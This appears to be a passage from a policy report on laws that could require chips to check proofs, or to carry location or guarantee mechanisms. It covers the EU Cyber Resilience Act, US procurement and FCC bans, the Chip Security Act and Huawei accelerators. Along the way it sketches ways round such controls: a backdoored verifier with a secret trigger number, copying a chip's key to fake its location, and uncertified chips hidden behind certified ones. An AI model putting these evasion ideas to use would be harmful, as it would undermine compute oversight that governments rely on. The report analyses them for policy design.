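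The Act named these categories but left their descriptions to a later regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025). HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that this regulation took effect on December 21, 2025, and does not amend the Act.

Under these descriptions, a class I microcontroller has functions such as encryption, authentication or secure key storage that "aim to secure other products, networks or services beyond the microcontroller itself". A class II microcontroller must also be designed to resist attack at level 2 or 3 of AVA_VAN, a scale in the Common Criteria, which is an international standard for evaluating security products. Higher levels assume attackers with more skill, time and equipment. A secure element must be designed to resist attack at level 4 or above.

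A product's class depends on its core function, so containing a chip from a stricter class doesn't move a device into that class. For the same reason, a smartphone with a built-in password manager is still classed as a smartphone. An electronics company could therefore put a class II microcontroller in a washing machine and still self-assess the washing machine.

### Leaving out the verifier means less scrutiny

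A general-purpose microcontroller with no security function belongs in the default class. The STM32F103 and GD32F103 probably belong there too, because their best-known protection, which stops a debugger from reading the chip's own firmware, doesn't secure anything beyond the chip.

Chip A would probably be in a stricter class. Its verifier is a hardware protection mechanism, which fits the class I description well if it is meant to stop programs from attacking other machines, but less well if it is meant to prevent, say, the design of a biological weapon. Tegmark and Omohundro also want such chips to be tamperproof, which could move chip A into class II or even the critical category. If chip B has no security functions of its own, its manufacturer can assess it without outside help.

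So a company can get lighter treatment by leaving the check out. This makes sense for the Act's purpose, because other products may depend on A's security functions, which B lacks. But if a legislature copied these categories into a law on proof checks, it would put the heaviest burden on the companies that comply.

The size of this advantage depends on the chip. Many newer microcontrollers have built-in encryption or secure key storage, and a version of B with these features could be in class I even without a verifier. An outside assessor might then examine B closely but would have no reason to fail it for accepting unproved programs.

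The Commission can add product categories to the stricter classes without new legislation. It could perhaps add one for chips above a certain computing speed, which B could avoid only by becoming a worse chip. But this would change only how B's maker proves that the chip meets the existing requirements. A duty to include a verifier would need a new requirement, which probably only the EU's legislators could add.

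National authorities can also restrict or withdraw even a product that complies with the Act if it poses both a significant cybersecurity risk and a risk to, for example, people's health or safety. A cybersecurity risk is significant only if the product's technical characteristics make a seriously harmful incident highly likely. An authority might show this for a particular chip, but it would be hard to show for every microcontroller that lacks a verifier.

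A single EU country couldn't easily fill the gap, because the Act stops countries from adding their own cybersecurity requirements for products on general sale. A country can set stricter requirements for government purchases or specific uses if they are necessary and proportionate, so it might be able to require proof-checking chips in its power stations.

### Does a compatible chip count as a spare part?

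The Act exempts spare parts that replace identical components and are made to the same specifications. Legislators wanted people to be able to keep repairing their devices. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidance limits the exemption to parts supplied specifically to repair products already on the market or extend their life. A spare part that isn't identical counts as a product in its own right and must comply with the Act.

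An independent reimplementation almost certainly fails this test. The GD32F103 differs from the STM32F103 in its silicon, minimum voltage and flash memory, and GigaDevice built it to its own specifications. A licensed second source that works from the original designer's specifications is much more likely to pass.

The exemption covers chip B when it replaces another B, but not when it replaces chip A, because A and B aren't identical. If a device contained B from the start, a repairer could keep fitting new Bs under the exemption, even if the EU later required verifiers in new chips.

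For now, B's maker would lose little by failing to qualify. It would have to meet the ordinary requirements, which don't include a verifier. Meeting them might even help B, because the EU's right-to-repair directive protects compatible parts only if they comply with EU law.

Swapping the chip in an existing device can also create duties. Under the Act, a change that affects whether a product meets the security requirements is a *substantial modification*, and a business that makes such a change and then sells the product takes on the manufacturer's duties for at least the part it affected. A refurbisher that replaces A with B and resells the device could take on these duties if the device's security depended on the verifier. An owner who makes the same swap and keeps the device has no such duty because they aren't supplying it to anyone.

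### What device makers must check

A manufacturer that builds someone else's component into its product must exercise *due diligence*, which means taking reasonable care that the component doesn't compromise the product's security. How much care depends on the risk. The Act suggests four kinds of check:

- whether the component's maker has shown that it complies, for example with a CE marking
- whether the component receives regular security updates
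- whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it
- how it performs in additional security tests

The device's manufacturer doesn't have to do all four. It also can't rely on the CE marking at first, because its suppliers may have sold it the chips before the main duties began.

After the sale, the manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its chips, for the length of the support period. If it finds one in a component, it must tell that component's maker. These duties give it a financial reason to choose chips carefully, because hardware flaws like those Obermaier and colleagues found may require new chips, and a software update can't replace the chips in washing machines already sold.

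Suppose a company that makes washing machines replaces an ST microcontroller with one from GigaDevice during a shortage. It must keep its documentation up to date and consider whether the new chip creates new security risks. If its product depends on the chip's firmware protection, the company would also have good reason to test that protection by attacking it.

Due diligence does not currently require device makers to check for a verifier, unless the device's own security depends on one. But if the EU made verifiers mandatory, the same duty would give every device maker a reason to reject B. B's maker would break the law by selling the chip, and its importer would break it by importing the chip. A manufacturer that knowingly built B into a product could also be liable. The FCC's broadcast flag rule would have put a similar duty on buyers of demodulators.

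### Section 5949 and federal purchases

Section 5949 of the US defense act for fiscal 2023 instead bars federal agencies from buying electronic products that contain chips from certain Chinese companies. President Biden signed the act on December 23, 2022, and the ban takes effect five years after that, according to Baker McKenzie's *US President Signs NDAA Introducing Prohibitions on Chinese Semiconductor Products* (2023).

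The section names Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes chips for other companies, and two memory makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies. It also covers their subsidiaries and affiliates. The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce can add other companies after consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the Director of the FBI, as Akin Gump's *New Prohibition on Federal Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2023) explains.

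The council that writes federal purchasing rules had three years to issue regulations. It published only a proposal, on February 17, 2026, about two months after the deadline. *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) reports that the council took comments until April 20 and that the proposed rule would take effect on December 23, 2027.

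The ban may apply to a device with a GD32 inside even though GigaDevice isn't one of the three named companies. It covers chips that a named company or its affiliate "designed, produced, or provided", according to *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*. If SMIC made a batch of GigaDevice-branded chips, the ban would cover that batch. It would also cover GigaDevice's chips if an ownership link to a named company were close enough to make GigaDevice an affiliate. A buyer can't tell from the part number whether SMIC made the chips or whether GigaDevice is an affiliate.

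The same law article warns that contractors may have to redesign products to replace banned chips. A drop-in replacement from a company outside the ban would make this much easier, because the contractor might be able to keep its circuit board and most of its firmware. A rule against certain makers could therefore increase demand for lawful substitutes, whether or not they perform any particular check.

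Section 5949 doesn't stop anyone from selling the named companies' chips to private customers, so someone who wants to run unproved programs at home could still buy one.

### The FCC's ban on listed companies' components

The FCC's rule also affects private buyers, because most electronic products that emit radio energy need FCC authorization before sale in the United States. The FCC keeps a *Covered List* of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. In 2022 it stopped authorizing equipment on the list, including telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. However, another company could still put a Huawei chip in its own router.

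The FCC partly closed this gap in October 2025, when it barred devices that contain a listed company's modular transmitter, a ready-made radio unit. On July 22, 2026, it extended the ban to "logic-bearing hardware components". Under the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), if the agency would refuse to authorize a device made entirely by a listed company, it will also refuse any other maker's device that contains such a component made by that company.

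Industry groups complained that the term "logic-bearing hardware" was too vague, so the FCC defined it, based on its existing definition for digital devices. The term covers any component, including a single chip, that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second. Practically every modern microcontroller qualifies. The STM32F103's top speed, for example, is 8,000 times that threshold. The definition excludes resistors, plastic cases and motors without digital controllers.

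The ban was due to start 30 days after official publication. The public also had 30 days from publication to comment on the FCC's further proposals, and Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* gives that deadline as September 8, 2026, so the ban probably took effect around then. The ban applies only to new authorizations, so companies can keep selling models the FCC had already approved.

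The FCC deliberately left several gaps. It did not ban listed companies' software or firmware, citing a lack of support in the comments and the difficulty of enforcement. It also declined, for now, to ban components from every company under a foreign adversary's control. One commenter wanted it to add the companies named in section 5949 to the Covered List, but the FCC replied that it can't add companies without a finding from one of the sources named in the law that created the list.

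The rule would block a new router containing a GD32 only if GigaDevice, or another company that counts as the chip's producer, is on the Covered List for that kind of equipment. The FCC looks at all the circumstances to decide who produced something, so a listed company can't avoid the rule by selling its chip under another brand.

The FCC's authority is also stronger than it was for the broadcast flag. In 2021 Congress told it to stop authorizing equipment on the Covered List, and the FCC chose its threshold of 9,000 pulses per second to match the lowest frequency at which it regulates radio interference. A rule about which programs a chip may run would have neither an instruction from Congress nor a link to radio interference to support it.

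### What each kind of rule would miss

Suppose one law requires every chip of a certain type to check proofs, and another bans chips from listed companies. They would treat the same four chips very differently:

| Chip | Law that requires the check | Law that bans listed makers |
|---|---|---|
| Has a verifier, maker not listed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has no verifier, maker not listed | Banned | Allowed |
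| Has a verifier, maker listed | Allowed | Banned |
| Has no verifier, maker listed | Banned | Banned |

Chip B is in the second row if its maker is an ordinary company. A list of makers doesn't cover it until the government adds that company, and a new company could then sell the same kind of chip. A rule based on function would cover the new company's chip from its first day on sale.

A function rule depends on testing. A simple test would expose B, but judging whether a verifier resists attack takes more work, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires outside experts to assess tamper-resistant chips. A maker rule requires no testing, but the name on the package may not be enough to apply it, since different companies may design, manufacture and package the same chip. The FCC expects manufacturers to keep lists of the components in their products and who made them.

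The best argument for a maker rule is that testing can miss deliberate sabotage. The FCC points out that malicious circuits can lie dormant for years and are exceptionally hard to detect. A dishonest company could, for example, build a verifier that rejects every bad proof an inspector tries but accepts any program that begins with a secret number. If the number were 128 bits long, trying every value at a billion per second would take an inspector more than $10^{22}$ years.

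A government that required proof checks might therefore want both kinds of rule, one to make companies include a verifier and the other to exclude companies it doesn't trust to build one honestly. The EU has already combined them to some extent. When authorities assess a product's risk under the Cyber Resilience Act, they must also consider non-technical factors, such as a foreign government's influence over the supplier. US export controls on AI chips have also combined technical limits with lists of companies.

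## AI accelerators: who could make an equivalent without the check

A law requiring proof checks would mainly target accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models. These are much harder to make than replacements for the STM32F103, whose makers needed only ordinary chip plants and a modest budget. Nvidia designs most accelerators, and a few factories in East Asia manufacture nearly all of them.

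However, buyers who want an accelerator without a proof check can use existing ones instead of waiting for a new manufacturer. No accelerator now on sale has the check, and companies own millions that will keep working for years after any law takes effect. New chips would matter more as the old ones failed or used too much electricity for the work they did.

### Harder to make than a microcontroller

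| | Microcontroller like the STM32F103 | Leading accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Typically 40 to 180 nanometers | About 3 to 7 nanometers |
| Companies with suitable factories | Dozens | Four: TSMC, Samsung, Intel and, at the older end, SMIC |
| Memory | A little flash in the same package | Stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from three companies |
| Packaging | Ordinary plastic case | Processor and memory mounted side by side with very fine wiring |
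| Design cost | Perhaps a few million dollars | Often hundreds of millions |
| Time to a working substitute | A year or two | Several years, plus the software |

The last two rows are rough estimates. A process's size in nanometers no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) puts the Ascend accelerator, made by the Chinese company Huawei, at 7 nanometers and Nvidia's GPUs at 4.

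Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced processes need to print a chip's patterns. Export controls stop ASML from selling them to China, so SMIC prints its finest layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, compared with about three for similar chips from TSMC in Taiwan. A company that finds a mistake in its first batch could therefore wait most of a year for a corrected one.

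An accelerator also needs memory fast enough to keep its processor supplied with a large model's data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory, and US rules restrict its sale to China. Huawei has developed its own, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), but Epoch AI, a research group, still considers memory the bottleneck in Huawei's production.

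AMD, Google and Amazon also design accelerators that are lawful equivalents of Nvidia's, so patents and layout rights have not kept well-funded rivals out. But all three companies are American and rely heavily on TSMC, so one US law could bind them all. Companies that US law doesn't bind are harder cases, and Huawei is the largest of them.

### Modules, racks and CUDA

Pin compatibility matters much less for accelerators, because data centers buy the chips already mounted on boards. Nvidia sells many of its GPUs on modules in its own SXM format, or in complete racks of 72. AMD and Intel have used OAM, an open format that fixes a module's size, connectors and power supply. A server built for OAM could take modules from several companies, but the modules may differ in cooling, firmware and the links between chips. Buyers therefore usually choose a server that its maker has tested with one type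 of module. A new manufacturer can avoid this compatibility problem by selling whole servers, which need only power, cooling and a network connection.

Software is the bigger obstacle. Since 2007 Nvidia has offered CUDA, a set of programming tools and libraries for its GPUs. A program written for CUDA doesn't run directly on another company's chip. AMD supplies tools that convert much of the source code, but programmers must still test the result and often retune it for speed. Nvidia's license also forbids decompiling the output of its tools to make it run on other chips, a restriction similar to the limits Altera and ST placed on their software.

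Many AI developers use PyTorch instead of writing CUDA code themselves. PyTorch is a free framework that translates common operations into instructions for whichever chip is present, much as Zephyr does for microcontrollers. A model that uses only common operations may be fairly easy to move to another accelerator. One that relies on hand-tuned CUDA code may run slowly or not at all until someone rewrites that code. At half the speed, training takes twice as many chips or twice as long.

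Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Training a model is harder than running one, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes a plan by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, to train its next model mainly on Huawei chips. DeepSeek's partnership with Huawei has so far covered running models.

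Unlike a drop-in microcontroller, an accelerator that omits the proof check doesn't need to run the certified chip's software unchanged. Someone who wants to run an unproved AI model needs only a version of that model that works on the new accelerator, and someone training a new model may have no existing software to match.

### Huawei's accelerators in late 2026

The AI Track reports that Huawei began mass production of the Ascend 950PR in March 2026. It estimates that the chip is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, a weaker GPU that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules. That comparison uses 4-bit numbers, which the H20 doesn't support directly, so nobody can confirm it by running the same calculation on both chips. The 950PR still trails Nvidia's older H200 in computing speed and memory bandwidth.

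The next Ascend should narrow Huawei's gap with Nvidia in memory. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, will have 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second, 2.4 times that of the Ascend 950. Nvidia's B300, which shipped in 2025, had the same capacity and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. Huawei will therefore be about two years behind in memory, which is only part of an accelerator's performance.

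Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, but SETN's *中國輝達？* (2026) reports that it cut the planned size of its Ascend 960 cluster from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts blamed on shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version will arrive three quarters ahead of schedule, but that Huawei admits it can't make enough. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said it could not meet demand even within China, and SETN reports that it has no capacity to expand abroad in the near term.

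*Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. According to RCR Wireless, Huawei planned in 2025 to make 600,000 of its older Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also sell accelerators, but The AI Track expects Huawei to have about 60% of the domestic market by the end of the year.

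These numbers are small next to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. Both sources put Huawei far behind, but the second claim is hard to reconcile with a share anywhere near 4%, because a hundredfold increase would then take Huawei to about four times Nvidia's 2026 output.

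### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a chip mandate before the US Congress is the Chip Security Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster and Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025. It would require exported accelerators to have some means of detecting whether someone has diverted them to a country such as China, but it doesn't concern what programs they run.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is a version offered for the House defense bill on June 28, and the final text may differ. It covers chips and computers in certain export-control categories, chiefly 3A090, along with "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It excludes ordinary central processors, network switch chips and anything not designed or marketed for data centers.

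Category 3A090 relies on capability thresholds. The main measure is *total processing performance*:

$$\mathrm{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

The calculation uses whichever number format gives the highest result, and a data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more is in the strictest part of the category. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. An STM32F103 scores at most 0.005, about a millionth of the threshold. A second measure, *performance density*, divides the score by the area of silicon, so a company can't easily escape the category by splitting a large processor into several small ones. A companion amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) takes both measures from the same category.

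Such performance thresholds would suit a proof-check law better than a copy-protection law. A manufacturer could escape the 1992 audio law by designing a recorder for computer files, but could escape a performance threshold only by selling a slower chip. A test of whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centers is weaker, because a buyer might fill a warehouse with graphics cards sold for games.

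The June version lets the Commerce Department choose among several security mechanisms and vary them by region and company:

- periodic audits or inventories where the chips are supposed to be
- written attestations, from a US company or another that Commerce considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for
- location checks in which a chip answers a signal from a trusted server
- other methods that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

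In a typical location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes time $t$ means that the chip is no farther away than

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply but can't make it seem closer, unless someone copies its key to another device near the server.

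| Time after enactment | Commerce Department's duty or power |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Propose regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism on covered exports |
| 2 years | Report on whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| About 4 years | Latest date to require stronger mechanisms identified in that first report |

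Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original bill required the first mechanisms within 180 days. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so smugglers could move chips before or after an inspector came. The June text weakened the duty further. It requires reliable checks only as far as they fit Commerce's own recommendations, whereas the committee's March text had called for them "to the maximum extent practicable".

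The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed adding it and related bills to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) calls the endorsement significant, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

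### Why the Act would miss a foreign equivalent

The duty applies only when a covered product is "exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred" under US export law. It would therefore not apply to an Ascend chip that Huawei designs, SMIC manufactures and a Chinese company buys, even though "functionally equivalent" would describe the chip well.

The US claims export authority over some chips made abroad with American technology, which is how it can control exports of Nvidia GPUs from Taiwan. For this reason, the Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate US rules. A lawyer might argue that the Act covers Ascend chips too. But Huawei is unlikely to ask Commerce for approval, and a mechanism for detecting diversion to China would have little purpose in a chip made in China for Chinese customers.

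The June version requires Commerce to assess foreign competition every year. Commerce may waive the requirements if they harm US competitiveness and national security, and if its other export powers haven't dealt with a large enough supply of foreign chips "not covered by the requirements of this section". So if companies exempt from the rule became serious competitors, Commerce would probably relax it for the companies it covers.

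Three other provisions would have to change before the Act could support a proof check. It doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. It puts no duty on companies that only manufacture chips for others, such as TSMC, although Tegmark and Omohundro saw the chip plant as a place to enforce their standard. It also gives Commerce no mandate to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. A check that blocks unproved programs would surely count as such a mechanism.

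### What the sponsors and the industry disagree about

Supporters argue that export controls mean little if smugglers can evade them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says the bill would make it harder for Chinese companies to build AI models with smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing on December 3 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The sponsors also offer the industry a possible benefit, suggesting in the 2025 Senate bill (US Congress, 2025) that better tracking could allow more flexible export rules and larger shipments to friendly countries.

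The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

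This is one sponsor's recollection of conversations, with nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, Nvidia's products support it. Its Fleet Intelligence software lets customers monitor chips across data centers and can indicate which country the chips are in. According to Faisal, Nvidia said on November 30 that it would require foreign companies that rent out AI computing to adopt the software. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said the software helps detect and prevent smuggling but that no company can stop smuggling alone. Tracking is easier when customers cooperate, so the association may be right about tracking that withstands smugglers even if Nvidia can already track chips for customers who install its software.

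Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, which would let an advanced GPU connect only after a check that its operator had a license. That would be closer to a proof check because the hardware could be blocked from working. But a licensed operator could still run any program.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to chips that check what they are running. It proposes adding a second processor to accelerators to enforce agreed rules on AI development. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. Two of the four researchers, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, had also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

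The *guarantee processor* monitors how the accelerator is used and checks this against the rules, while a *secure enclosure* protects the equipment from tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) emphasizes an "interlock" design, which gives the guarantee processor direct access to the paths that carry the accelerator's data. One option is to build the interlock into the network controller that already handles traffic between chips. A company might also retrofit accelerators, millions of which are already in use.

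Suppose several countries agree to limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model. The guarantee processors could count the operations in a training run, add up the totals across the cluster and stop the run at the limit. They could also sign a statement that the company had stayed below the limit, without revealing the model or its training data. The parties can update the rules without replacing the hardware.

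As with a proof check, trusted hardware decides whether the accelerator may continue, but a guarantee processor can rely on measurements taken while the program runs rather than a proof supplied beforehand. That makes it more practical for today's AI models, which come with no proofs, but a limit on computing doesn't show that a model is safe. A guarantee processor could in principle check formal proofs too, if anyone could supply them.

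Like chip B, an accelerator without a guarantee processor does the same calculations, and may do them slightly faster. Petrie and Aarne discuss encrypted clusters. If only approved chips had the encryption keys, other chips couldn't join. But someone with enough unapproved chips could still connect them to each other. The proposal may therefore work best under a treaty in which every country with an advanced chip industry agrees to use it and can inspect the others.

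### Attestation in AI data centers

Nvidia's data-center GPUs since the H100 can already sign messages that identify them and report the state of their firmware. An AI company could therefore require an acceptable signed message before sending its model to rented chips, and a cloud company could require one from any hardware that joins its network.

A large data center is also hard to hide. Inspectors can find it by its buildings and power supply, count the accelerators inside and compare the total with the number that have answered challenges. That would help catch an owner who has certified chips answer the challenges while uncertified ones run the computations.

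If DeepSeek trains its next model on Ascend chips in China, no American company will be able to demand a signed reply. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so people elsewhere can run them without a signed reply.

### Can a few countries cover nearly all the supply?

There is a strong case that a few governments control the supply of AI accelerators in 2026. The United States has authority over most of the designers, Taiwan over the leading manufacturer, the Netherlands over the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and South Korea over two of the three main memory makers. If these governments required a proof check, Huawei could still make accelerators without it, but Epoch AI's estimate implies that its output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

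Figures on chip ownership support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, including chips bought from Nvidia and AMD, and that their share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at about 7% of that of the world's largest data center. A training run that took the largest site one month would take Horinger about 14 months, even if its chips worked together equally well.

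A small share can still be enough to cause harm. If world output doubles, 4% of it provides as much computing power as 8% did before. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training one. Broad coverage would therefore do most to slow the largest training runs and much less to stop people from running dangerous models that already exist.

The governments would also have to act together. Another bill in the defense package, the MATCH Act, gives allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The Dutch government has objected to it on behalf of ASML. A rule that required checks in every country's chips would burden these allies more, because it would apply to the products their own companies and citizens buy.

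Controlling a factory also doesn't guarantee that the factory knows its customers. In 2024, researchers who opened a Huawei accelerator found a processor made by TSMC, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. A factory could at least look for a verifier in each design, but a dishonest customer could include one that doesn't work.

### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Opponents of chip mandates warn that customers will turn to foreign suppliers. Technology companies led by the Information Technology Industry Council wrote to Congress in September that the Chip Security Act would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted", according to Roll Call. Huang told the Senate that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI on American technology. If buyers left, the United States would lose sales and influence over the chips those buyers use.

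China provides some evidence for this. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20 and mentioned American proposals for tracking chips, none of which had become law. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market before export controls at 90%. That share has since collapsed, while Huawei's revenue from AI chips is set to rise by 60% this year. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese chip production sped up as the United States tightened its controls.

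But export controls blocked purchases, whereas a mandate would let people buy a chip with an extra feature. China was also trying to replace foreign chips for its own reasons. When the US government licensed sales of the H200 in 2026, Chinese companies showed little interest, and these sales brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the second quarter. China's experience shows that a large country can move away from Nvidia when its government wants it to, but it is weak evidence of what a company in India or Brazil would do about a location check.

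For now such a company has few alternatives, since Huawei can't meet demand in China. This could change within a few years if Chinese memory production improves. The risk also depends on how much the check burdens the buyer. A location check takes a few milliseconds and doesn't interfere with an honest owner's work, so the owner has little reason to rewrite software for Huawei's Ascend chips. A proof check that blocked nearly all of today's AI models would give almost every buyer a reason to look for another supplier.
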